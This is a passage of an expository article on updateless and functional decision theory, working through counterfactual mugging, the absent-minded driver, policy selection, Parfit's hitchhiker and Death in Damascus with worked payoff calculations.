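and returns the output with the highest total. Here E is a list of execution histories ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, and U(E) is its utility. M is the mathematical intuition. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that P₁ would have history E₁, P₂ would have history E₂, and so on, if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For any given X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1.

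The formula has no separate term for how likely each program is to be the real universe. M covers only logical uncertainty about how the programs run. Uncertainty about which program is real belongs in U. If what the AI wants in one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, its utility function can take the form

U(E) = w₁u₁(E₁) + w₂u₂(E₂) + …

where uᵢ is the utility of a history of program Pᵢ and the weights wᵢ serve as prior probabilities. The weights stay the same whatever input arrives. X affects the calculation only by telling the algorithm which calls it is answering.

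### The mugging as a program

Dai's version of counterfactual mugging is a short program in which the coin is the other way round, so that Omega asks for the money after heads. The AI starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin lands tails, the program runs Omega's prediction of what S would return on the input "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". The two runs have equal weight, and utility is the AI's final balance. If Omega always predicts correctly, the results are:

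| Output of S on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

So S returns "give $100". Nesov calculated that the expected value of giving is $4,950 higher than that of refusing. S has received the input "heads", but it still includes the outcome after tails in its calculation, because that outcome depends on its output.

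Omega doesn't have to be a good predictor for S to pay. Let *a* be the probability that it predicts payment if S pays, and *b* the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. Paying is worth 50 + 5,000*a* dollars and refusing 100 + 5,000*b*, so S pays whenever *a* exceeds *b* by more than one percentage point.

The result depends on the weights. A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the AI's prior gives No-mega a weight of *p* and Omega a weight of 1 − *p*. A policy of paying gains the AI 4,950 × (1 − *p*) dollars on average, and a policy of refusing gains it 10,000 × *p*, so it should pay only if *p* is below about 0.33. An agent that updates could ignore No-mega once it met Omega, but a UDT agent has to keep using its original weights, so a bad prior can do it lasting harm.

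### Prediction without updating

Dai argues that an agent who never discards anything can still learn, because learning is already part of the calculation. Suppose a program never calls S with input X, and nothing in its run depends on what S returns for X. That program then adds the same amount to the expected utility of every output. Removing it and rescaling the weights of the remaining programs would not change which output is best, so S can ignore the program and get the same result as if S had updated.

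He illustrated this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. The program draws the balls one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw, it calls S with the list of colours so far, and S returns a probability that the next ball is red. After each draw, the program adds to the AI's score the base-2 logarithm of the probability that S gave to the colour that came up. The AI's goal is to maximise its average score over all 10! = 3,628,800 orders in which the balls can come out.

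Suppose S receives the input "red". Half of the orders begin with a white ball. In those, the program never calls S with "red", so they add the same amount to the score whatever S returns. In the other half, the second ball is red in four cases out of nine. If S returns *q*, its average score for the second ball in those orders is

(4/9) × log₂ *q* + (5/9) × log₂(1 − *q*)

which is highest at *q* = 4/9. A Bayesian who had updated on seeing a red ball would give the same answer, because four of the nine balls left are red. S reaches it without setting the probability of any order to zero.

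In Dai's sample run, the first seven balls are red, red, white, white, red, red and red. The best predictions are 0.5, 0.44, 0.38, 0.43, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. Only white balls are then left, so S gives red a probability of 0 for the last three. The final score is about −7.98. Every order gives this score, since the best predictions assign a probability of 1/252 to each of the 252 possible patterns of red and white.

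UDT therefore differs from ordinary updating only when the possibilities that an observation rules out still depend on the agent's response to it, as they do in counterfactual mugging but not in the urn. Dai returned to the question in November 2009, using axioms published by the economist Paolo Ghirardato. As the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* explains, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when she maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes's rule. Dai pointed out that counterfactual mugging and a problem about a forgetful driver both violate one of them.

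### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced this problem in 1997. A driver comes to two intersections, first X and then Y. They look the same to him, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving the road at X is worth 0, leaving at Y is worth 4, and continuing past both is worth 1.

Before he sets off, he can plan to continue with some probability *p* at any intersection he reaches. His expected payoff is

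*p*² × 1 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

The trouble starts when he reaches an intersection. Let α be his probability that he is at X. If he is at X, continuing with probability *p* from here on is worth 4*p* − 3*p*², as before. If he is at Y, it is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*. So he now seems to have an expected payoff of

α(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3*p*)

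Someone who follows the plan reaches Y two times for every three times he reaches X, so α is 3/5. The expression is then highest at *p* = 1/3. He has learned nothing unexpected, yet he now wants to abandon his plan. If he does, his average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry denied any inconsistency here, though they agreed that the driver has different things to consider when he plans and when he acts. The calculation supports them if he controls only the intersection he is at. Suppose he assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other one. Continuing now is worth 2 on average if he is at X and 1 if he is at Y. Leaving is worth 0 at X and 4 at Y. With α at 3/5, both options come to 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

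UDT avoids the question of where the driver is. The world program calls S at the first intersection and, if S continues, calls it again at the second. To let S randomise, the program gives it a random string as input each time. S computes the pattern of outputs with the highest average payoff over all possible strings, which is to leave on a third of them and continue on the rest. This matches the driver's plan at the start, and the calculation does not use α. If S could not randomise, it would have to give the same answer at both intersections, and it would continue, since a payoff of 1 is better than 0.

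The same method works for Sleeping Beauty. Suppose that each time she wakes, someone offers her a bet that loses $3 if the coin landed heads and wins $2 if it landed tails. If she always accepts, she loses $3 after heads and wins $4 after tails, for an average gain of 50 cents, so she should accept. If the bookmaker will honour only one bet after tails, she wins only $2, for an average loss of 50 cents, so she should decline. In the first case she bets like someone who thinks the probability of heads is 1/3, and in the second like someone who thinks it is 1/2. UDT determines what she should do in both cases, but not which probability is correct. People who wanted to know what Beauty should *believe* may feel that this answers a different question.

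### UDT compared with TDT

TDT and UDT both choose the output of a computation rather than a single physical act, so they agree on the simplest cases. In Newcomb's problem, the world program calls S once in the predictor's simulation and once when the agent makes her choice. If S returns "one box", it does so both times, and she gets the million.

TDT and UDT differ in how they work out the consequences of an agent's output. A TDT agent uses a causal graph with logical nodes. A UDT agent has no graph and consults her mathematical intuition, M, about how the world programs would run. UDT can therefore describe a predictor who proves a theorem about the agent instead of simulating her, a case that Yudkowsky had listed as unsolved for TDT. UDT doesn't solve this case, though, because M has to contain the correct answer and Dai did not explain how M would be given it. If you couldn't decide how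 to draw the arrows between 123 × 456 and 124 × 456 in a TDT graph, you wouldn't know what probabilities M should give either. Dai also left open whether M's probabilities are ordinary conditional probabilities, and his readers later disagreed about this.

A TDT agent also assigns utilities to outcomes in her own situation, given her observations, whereas a UDT agent assigns them to the histories of all the programs on her list, including those her observations show she is not in. Dai suggested that by default the list should cover every mathematical structure, as in the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all such structures physically exist. The AI would then try to "optimize" all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about.

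This makes ordinary selfishness hard to express. The utility function is fixed before any input arrives, so it can favour player A or player B, but not "whichever player I turn out to be". In Dai's Prisoner's Dilemma with amnesia, each player wants a short sentence for herself, whoever she is. UDT cannot represent that preference, although many people would consider it reasonable.

LessWrong Wiki's *Updateless decision theory* presents the theory mainly as a way to treat the agent as part of the world. CDT cuts the agent's choice off from its causes, whereas in UDT the agent is code inside the world programs, and its choice is whatever that code returns. UDT also avoids the problem of an AI that cares only about its sensory inputs, because the utility function applies to what happens in the world programs, not to the input X.

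### What Dai left open

Dai acknowledged that his theory had major gaps. The mathematical intuition stands in for a theory of logical uncertainty, which nobody had. Even with such a theory, maximising expected utility might be the wrong way to handle uncertainty about mathematics, and Dai called his use of it a "temporary placeholder". He described the algorithm as a search through every possible output only to keep the description simple. He also assumed that somebody could translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs, which he named as a second major open problem. The gaps are easy to see in McAllister's formula, which specifies what kind of thing M and U are but not how to build them.

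Games with other players were a further difficulty. A commenter on Dai's post imagined that Omega asks two people to each design an AI. The AIs will face problems like Newcomb's and counterfactual mugging separately, then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each other without seeing each other's code. Each designer receives her own AI's total score. If it is rational for the designers to defect, they should want their AIs to defect too, even if that means adding an exception to an otherwise updateless algorithm.

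The commenter looked for a rule without exceptions, and suggested that an AI should do whatever its creator would have wanted. The AI would imagine that its creator had time to list the best output for every possible input, and then give the output listed for the input it had received. An AI following this rule pays Omega and defects when its creator would. Another commenter called it "pass the buck" decision theory, because it leaves open how the creator should decide.

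A last problem is that the formula evaluates outputs for one input at a time. The driver's solution requires S to leave on a third of the random strings and continue on the others. If S receives one string and expects its outputs on all the others to be divided this way, leaving and continuing are equally good for that string. The formula therefore does not determine whether the string belongs to the third on which S should leave. In February 2010, Dai changed the algorithm to choose its responses to all inputs together.

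## UDT 1.1: choosing a whole policy

Dai often described UDT as finding the best overall strategy and then doing whatever that strategy prescribes for the input it receives. But the algorithm he published in August 2009 looks only for the best output for that input. He had assumed that outputs chosen this way would add up to the best strategy, because the algorithm considers how its outputs on different inputs are logically connected. In February 2010 he found a game in which they don't. He repaired the algorithm, calling the new version UDT1.1 and the original UDT1.

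### Two numbered copies

Omega tells you that it has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Your number is 1. You and the other copy must each choose option A or option B without communicating. If you choose differently, you each get $10. If you choose the same option, you both get nothing.

UDT1 considers only what to return on the input "1". To compare A with B, it has to ask its mathematical intuition what the other copy would do in each case. The options are interchangeable, so the answer should treat them alike:

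- If the other copy would match your choice, A and B are both worth $0.
- If the other copy would choose the opposite, A and B are both worth $10.
- If the other copy is equally likely to choose either option whatever you do, A and B are both worth $5.

UDT1 therefore always faces a tie. If it breaks ties alphabetically, it returns A. The other copy runs the same code, finds the same tie on the input "2", and also returns A. Both get nothing, even if each expected $10.

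A reader on LessWrong pointed out that UDT1 would win with suitable beliefs. Suppose copy 1 believes that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 believes that copy 1 will choose A whatever copy 2 does. Copy 1 then chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and both beliefs are true. Nesov called this cheating. The mathematical intuition is meant to be a general method for working out what follows from an output, but here someone has already solved the game and supplied the solution as beliefs.

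Dai agreed that the game itself is easy, but argued that an algorithm can't solve it just by considering the logical connections between its outputs. He suspected that timeless decision theory had the same fault, but did not understand that theory well enough to be sure.

### Choosing a mapping

Before using its input, UDT 1.1 goes through every mapping from inputs to outputs that it could implement and computes what would happen under each.

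| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two mappings still tie, but the tie does no harm. Both copies break it by the same rule, so they choose the same mapping, and that mapping gives them different options.

In McAllister's notation, UDT1 receives input X and returns the output Y that maximises

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

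UDT1.1 instead finds the mapping *f*\* that maximises

EU(*f*) = Σ_E M(*f*, E) × U(E)

and on receiving input X it returns *f*\*(X). M(*f*, E) is the probability that the world programs would have the execution histories E if the algorithm implemented the mapping *f*, and U(E) is again the utility of those histories. X does not appear in EU(*f*), so the algorithm can do the whole calculation before it receives any input. If it remembers *f*\*, it never has to repeat the calculation.

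The absent-minded driver should leave the road on a third of his random strings, and the change also settles which third. UDT1.1 picks one mapping from strings to actions, and the driver looks up the action for the string he has received.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls this method "policy selection" and gives a general argument that it never does worse than conditioning on observations, measured by expected utility before any observations come in. An agent who selects policies can always act as if she were conditioning on her observations, because doing so is itself a policy, but an agent who conditions on her observations can't always imitate the best policy.

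### One's selves as players in a game

*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of posts about making UDT practical, treats an agent's selves in different situations as players in a one-shot game. They have the same utility function because they all judge outcomes from the same prior. If they updated, each would care only about its own situation, and their interests could conflict. But even players with the same utility function can reach a Nash equilibrium that is worse than their best joint plan.

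For example, suppose two copies of an agent are in separate rooms, one red and one blue. Each room has two numbered buttons, and the copies share these winnings:

| | Blue room presses 1 | Blue room presses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red room presses 1 | $100 | $0 |
| Red room presses 2 | $0 | $200 |

Both copies should press 2. But if each is sure the other will press 1, each does best to press 1 as well, and their beliefs turn out to be correct. If the copy in the red room thinks the other will press 2 with probability *q*, pressing 2 is worth 200*q* dollars and pressing 1 is worth 100(1 − *q*), so she presses 2 only if *q* is above 1/3.

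If the rooms looked the same, UDT1 would receive the same input in both and have to give the same output, so it would compare $100 with $200 and press 2. When the rooms are different colours, it presses 2 only if its mathematical intuition assigns a high enough probability to the other copy pressing 2 as well. UDT1.1 compares all four mappings from rooms to buttons and chooses "press 2 in both rooms".

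How often the two versions differ depends on how one specifies the mathematical intuition. In another button game, an experimenter tells each copy which button to press, and the instructions may differ. The copies win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. A UDT1 agent who acts only on what she can prove may be stuck, because if the other copy has a different instruction, she cannot prove that obeying her own leads to $500. An agent who uses probabilities avoids this problem. If the other copy would obey with probability *a* when she obeys, obeying is worth 100 + 400*a* dollars, and disobeying is never worth more than $100.

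*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves that the globally best policy is always locally optimal for agents who remember nothing and act only on their current observation. Such an agent may be unsure where she is, so she weights each possible place by how often she expects to visit it, which is called the self-indication assumption (SIA). Her policy is *locally optimal* if she could not gain by changing what she does now while keeping the rest of the policy fixed. The absent-minded driver therefore has no reason to abandon the best plan once he is on the road, although a plan can be locally optimal without being the best one.

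To see this, change the driver's payoffs so that leaving at the first intersection is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and continuing past both is worth 2. If he continues with probability *p* at each intersection, he expects

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 0 + *p*² × 2 = 1 − *p* + 2*p*²

The payoff is highest at *p* = 1, where it is 2. If his policy is always to leave, any intersection he reaches must be the first. If he continued just this once, he would leave at the second and get 0 instead of 1, so he sticks to his policy. Small changes to the policy don't help either, because the payoff falls from 1 at *p* = 0 to 0.875 at *p* = 1/4 before it starts to rise. UDT1 avoids this problem because both intersections give it the same input, so any change in its output applies to both.

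The proof assumes that a predictor runs an exact copy of the agent. In more general problems, the best policy may fail the local test. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves that in some problems, a CDT agent who chooses act by act would not endorse the best policy, whatever theory she holds about where she is, as long as the theory meets certain general conditions.

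UDT1.1 relies on the players having the same code and preferences. Players who want different things have no single best mapping to find. Dai reasoned that if logical connections are not enough to coordinate two copies who want the same thing, they may not lead agents with different goals to a good and fair outcome either. He suggested a top-down approach of specifying a fair way to merge the players' preferences and then finding out how to get them to join.

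### The cost of comparing policies

UDT1 compares only the outputs available for one input, but UDT1.1 has to compare every possible mapping. Suppose an agent receives *n* observations in a row, each from a set of |O| possibilities, and then chooses one of |A| acts. There are |O|ⁿ possible histories. A policy picks an act for each of them, so there are |A| to the power |O|ⁿ policies. With two acts and two possible observations at each step, the numbers are:

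| Observations | Histories | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

A computer that checked a billion policies a second would need about four seconds for five observations and 585 years for six. An agent who also acts after each of the earlier observations has even more policies to compare.

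Diffractor points out that for any policy, there could be an environment that rewards that policy and punishes every other. Whatever search method an agent uses in such an environment, it may have to try every policy unless it already knows the right one. Just describing how an arbitrary environment responds to each policy takes more numbers than there are policies. UDT1.1 assumes that the agent has all this information from the start and does not explain how the agent got it.

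Finding the best policy can be hard even when the problem is fully specified. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) proves that finding the best strategy is NP-hard for games with one forgetful player, a class that includes the absent-minded driver. A fast general method would therefore also solve a huge range of other problems for which no fast method is known. Even finding a good approximation is hard. Locally optimal strategies of the kind a CDT agent would accept are easier to find. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a computer can find them to a reasonable precision in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

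### UDT1.01 and other proposals

Diffractor hoped to get most of the benefit of UDT1.1 with less computation by going back to choosing one act at a time while keeping track of the whole policy. The series begins with environments in which an act's effect on later observations does not depend on what the agent would do in other situations. These environments take far fewer numbers to describe. With two acts, two possible observations and five steps, the total falls from about 275 billion to about 4,000.

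This restriction does not make it safe to choose each act separately, as a small example called the Surprise Game shows. An agent can take a safe reward worth 0.5 or fight a monster. She gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the probability that it is prepared equals her own probability *p* of fighting. Her expected payoff is

0.5(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.5*p* − *p*²

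which is highest at *p* = 1/4, where it is 9/16. Whether she should fight now therefore depends on how often she fights in general.

Diffractor proposed that the agent start with an estimate of her own policy, ask which act she would gain most by taking slightly more often, and take that act. In the Surprise Game, she fights if she thinks she fights less than a quarter of the time, and otherwise plays safe. If she predicts herself accurately, she ends up fighting about a quarter of the time without rolling dice.

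This method can get stuck at a local optimum. In the game with the coloured rooms, an agent who expects to press 1 in both rooms would lose money by pressing 2 slightly more often in either room, so she keeps winning $100 instead of $200. Diffractor expected this problem to matter less in realistic cases, where there are many more ways to adjust a policy, but did not prove it.

A mapping also cannot cover everything an agent learns. To choose one, she has to work out things like how likely a war is and how her policy would affect that. The results are new information that she has not planned how to respond to. If she extends the mapping to cover them, choosing the larger mapping takes more calculations, which produce more results. Under UDT1.01, the agent therefore plans her responses to events in the environment but uses the results of her calculations as they arrive. She relies on her current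 beliefs about an act's ordinary effects, but she defers to an earlier self's beliefs about the effects it has, through predictors, on the past or on situations she is not in.

Diffractor argued that, whatever an agent already does, switching to UDT1.01 slightly more often helps at least as much as switching to any other algorithm. The argument needs strong assumptions, which Diffractor found worrying. The algorithm also did not work directly with a logical inductor, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. Diffractor planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but the series page lists only five.

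Other researchers have questioned the fixed prior. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* collects proposals from 2023 onwards that let an agent change some of her probabilities without fully updating on what she observes.

Infra-Bayesian agents also evaluate whole policies, but they use a set of possible environments instead of a single prior. Such an agent chooses the policy whose result in its worst environment is best. Because the worst environment can depend on the policy, the set can represent some predictors. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a working implementation for small problems in which nothing carries over from one choice to the next, including some like Newcomb's. A 2021 result by Bell and colleagues partly motivated this work. They showed that in Newcomb-like problems, agents that learn a separate value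 for each act can settle only on a policy whose acts look best to an agent that expects to follow it. The best policy may not meet this condition.

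## Functional decision theory

Dai published UDT 1.1 as a blog post for readers who already knew the earlier versions. Functional decision theory (FDT) restates the same ideas for academic philosophers. It replaces Dai's mathematical intuition with a causal graph like the one in timeless decision theory (TDT). FDT appeared in two papers in 2017, but Soares and Benja Fallenstein had already worked out its core.

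### Two ideas from updateless decision theory

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein took two ideas from Dai's theory: an agent should choose policies instead of acts, and she should work out consequences by changing the output of her algorithm, not her physical act. They used two blackmail problems to show why an agent needs both.

An AI has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code has built a virus that would cost the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. The AI can stop the virus by paying $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay.

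If the AI follows causal decision theory (CDT), it pays once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the AI instead chose a policy, it would choose to refuse, and the researcher would not release the virus. So CDT works well enough in this problem if it is applied to policies.

Suppose the researcher has a stolen copy of the AI's original code, and the AI can rewrite itself before the researcher decides. The AI should make itself refuse, since the researcher could foresee this refusal from the original code. But a CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect what the original code implies, so it stays vulnerable and might even pay to avoid being fixed. Choosing a whole policy doesn't help, because the policy can't causally affect the original code either. To avoid this, the AI has to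 treat its own decision and the researcher's prediction as depending on the same algorithm.

Soares and Fallenstein tried two ways of stating the combined theory. The first uses a graph with a node for the agent's algorithm. The agent sets this node to each policy in turn, recomputes whatever depends on it, and adopts the best policy. They had no general method for drawing such a graph. Finding every exact copy of the algorithm would not be enough, since an opponent might match the agent's choice 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise.

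The second way uses formal proofs instead of a graph. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some policy leads to each one, and adopts the first policy for which she finds a proof. In the case of the stolen code, she can prove that refusing means losing nothing, so she refuses.

This method has trouble with chance events, because there may be no proof of what a policy leads to. It also has trouble with false premises, since in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. For example, suppose a program always outputs "Low", which earns 1, when "Med" would earn 2 and "High" would earn 3. We can prove that the program does not output "Med", so we can also prove "if it outputs Med, it earns 3", and the method may pick "Med" as the program's best choice.

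An agent who applies the method to herself avoids this error, but her skill at prediction can still hurt her. In one game, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each wins that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less. A human who knows only that the agent is a powerful predictor writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

### Subjunctive dependence

The 2017 papers went back to using the graph. In March, MIRI's *New paper* (2017) announced FDT as the institute's proposal for a general-purpose decision theory. Soares and Levinstein summarized the theory as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." An agent who follows FDT asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output.

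When two physical systems compute the same function, as Yudkowsky's calculators on Mars and Venus did, the behaviour of both depends on that function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this *subjunctive dependence*.

Some examples show where the relation holds:

- A scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays. What she writes depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.
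- The Paris calculator is pink, and so, by coincidence, is one in Tokyo. Neither colour depends on the other. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.
- Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes, Soares and Levinstein explain, because the prediction does not depend on her reasoning.

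A predictor might look the agent up in an appointment book that says where she will be, instead of simulating her. Soares and Levinstein hold that if she considers the book reliable, its contents depend on the output of her algorithm. This goes beyond the definition, since a book does not compute anything. They also want this dependence to hold for a rough approximation of the agent, and admit that this requires a theory of similarity between algorithms, which nobody has.

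### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares state the three theories in the same notation. P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph, x is what she has observed, and V is the utility she ends up with. E stands for expected value. Each theory tells her to take the act *a* that maximises one of these quantities:

- EDT: E(V | Obs = x, Act = *a*)
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*))

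In the last line, FDT(P, G, x) is a node in the graph, representing what the FDT procedure outputs when given P, G and x. The node's name refers to the graph that contains it, but this self-reference is as harmless as the one in TDT's formula.

The FDT formula differs from CDT's in two ways. The agent intervenes on the output of her procedure, as under TDT, and there is no "Obs = x" term. An FDT agent uses her observation only to identify which node to set, namely the one for her output on that observation. As under updateless decision theory (UDT), she still counts the possibilities that a CDT agent would rule out after the same observation.

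The three formulas give the same result if an act is correlated with other things only because it causes them. Their results differ when, for example, somebody has predicted the act.

The published formula selects an act, not a policy. In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that selects a policy. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. They left the policy version out to keep the exposition simple. Soares and Levinstein also mention a preferred version and refer readers to Dai's 2009 post for details, although the algorithm in that post chose one output at a time.

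Because of this simplification, an agent who follows the published formula faces the same tie as UDT1 in Dai's game with two numbered copies.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a problem in which both older theories do badly. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

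Suppose the agent has reached the city. Under CDT, she refuses to pay, because paying costs $1,000 and cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she also refuses, because she already knows she is safe, and paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer.

In the desert, either agent can work out that she would refuse, so she cannot honestly promise to pay. The driver detects the lie and leaves her to die.

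An FDT agent in the city considers the node for "what my procedure outputs when I find myself in the city". The driver's judgement depends on that output, and so does whether the agent gets to the city at all. Suppose the driver is equally likely to be wrong about an honest promise and a false one, and count being alive as worth $1,000,000:

- Pay: 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010
- Refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

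So the agent pays, and the driver usually rescues her. If the driver predicts her choice correctly with probability *r*, paying has an expected value of $999,000 × *r* and refusing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × (1 − *r*). The agent should therefore pay whenever *r* is above about 50.03%, which is barely better than chance.

Yudkowsky had said that TDT solves this problem if one sets it up properly. But a TDT agent who took her rescue as given would refuse to pay, for the same reason as a CDT agent. The FDT formula prevents this by leaving out the observation.

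Adding $1,000 to every outcome of Parfit's hitchhiker gives the payoffs of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, so Yudkowsky and Soares think it is inconsistent to pay the driver but take both boxes when the large one is visibly full. They suggest that people are swayed by the thought of dying in the desert, or by the feeling that refusing to pay would betray someone who saved their life. This is a good argument against anyone who has both intuitions. A causal theorist can avoid the inconsistency by holding that paying the driver is also irrational, unless one cares about keeping one's word.

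An FDT agent accepts a loss for the sake of a policy only if that policy does better on average. In another of their problems, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability *e*, a policy of refusing costs the agent $1,000,000 × *e* on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000. The agent therefore refuses if *e* is 0.09%, even after receiving the blackmail letter, but pays if *e* is 0.11%.

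### Death in Damascus

In the Death in Damascus problem, which Gibbard and Harper made well known, Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death was already planning to meet him. A CDT agent facing this problem has trouble reaching a stable decision.

In Soares and Levinstein's version, you can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death is a perfect predictor and chose his city yesterday. If you avoid him, you live, and living is worth $1,000 to you.

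| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| You stay | $0 | $1,000 |
| You flee | $999 | −$1 |

Suppose you follow CDT and are 90% sure that you will stay, and therefore 90% sure that Death is in Damascus. Your choice cannot move him, so staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $999 − 0.1 × $1 = $899. Fleeing looks better. But as you become more confident that you will flee, you also become more confident that Death is in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better.

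The philosopher James Joyce, who defends CDT, proposed that you should keep revising your beliefs until neither option looks better. If *p* is your probability of staying, this happens when

1,000 × (1 − *p*) = 1,000 × *p* − 1

so *p* is 0.5005. Joyce says that you may then do either. If you choose with a mental coin weighted to match, you flee 49.95% of the time. Death can predict that coin as well, so you always die, and almost half the time you have also paid $1 for the journey.

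If you follow FDT, you intervene on the output of your decision procedure, and Death's prediction changes with it. You die whether you stay or flee, but fleeing costs $1, so you stay. The comparison doesn't depend on how likely you think you are to do either, so the verdict never reverses.

In Arif Ahmed's version, you can travel to Aleppo for free or pay $1 for a truly random coin that will decide where you go. Death can predict whether you will buy the coin, but not how it will land. It seems obvious that you should buy it, since it gives you an even chance of survival and you are certain to die without it.

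Under CDT, you should not buy the coin. In *Dicing with death*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz supposes that you are completely undecided, and 50% confident that you would survive whether you stayed or fled. Either choice then seems worth $500, while tossing the coin is worth ½ × $1,000 − $1 = $499. If you lean towards one city, going to the other seems worth even more than $500. Under FDT the coin is also worth $499, but you expect nothing from choosing a city yourself, so you buy it. An EDT agent buys it too.

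Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that another version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they devised a case meant to count against every standard version. In it, you can go to Aleppo for free, stay in Damascus, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
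|---|---|---|---|
| You go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| You stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| You climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing is worse than either alternative, so a CDT agent never climbs. She dies in one of the cities and gets nothing. FDT and EDT agents climb and get $500.

Soares and Levinstein chose these cases because they thought nearly everyone would agree about them, unlike Newcomb's problem. They seem to be right about the coin. But Olympus has the same structure as Newcomb's problem: one act is worse in every state but reliably goes with a better state. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has already rejected that kind of act, so she has little reason to choose it on Olympus.

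### Lesions and the choice of graph

The smoking lesion was one of the main reasons for developing TDT. Yudkowsky and Soares show that an FDT agent smokes, but they need an awkward graph to do so. The lesion changes what the agent wants, so the graph has one node for the output she would give if she loved smoking and another for the output she would give if she didn't. She has to choose without knowing which preference she has. Smoking comes out ahead by $1,000 times the probability that she has the lesion, because the output of the smoking-lover's procedure determines what she does only if she has it.

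They then dismiss the smoking lesion problem as "badly confused" because it requires people to be ignorant of their own desires and is unfair to EDT. In a population of EDT agents, nobody would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. Both 2017 papers instead use XOR blackmail, in which an agent receives a letter that makes paying a sign of good news but not a cause of it.

Joyce's *Murder Lesion* is a harder test. You are considering whether to shoot a tyrant. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the people without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A miss is worth −30, a hit is worth 10, and not shooting is worth 0.

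Two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so EDT values shooting at about −16.7 and recommends against it. Applying FDT requires first deciding how the lesion affects the choice. Soares and Levinstein point out that the lesion can't change FDT's output, which is a fixed function of its inputs. They therefore suppose that some people are wired to shoot or hold back automatically some of the time, that the lesion affects which wiring a person has, and that people otherwise follow FDT. When people follow FDT, the chance of having the lesion is still 20%, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and FDT recommends it.

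They admit that agents who shoot may do worse on average than agents who don't, but attribute this to factors that FDT cannot influence. They also say that filling in the story differently could change the answer. The verdict therefore depends on a modelling choice that Joyce's story leaves open.

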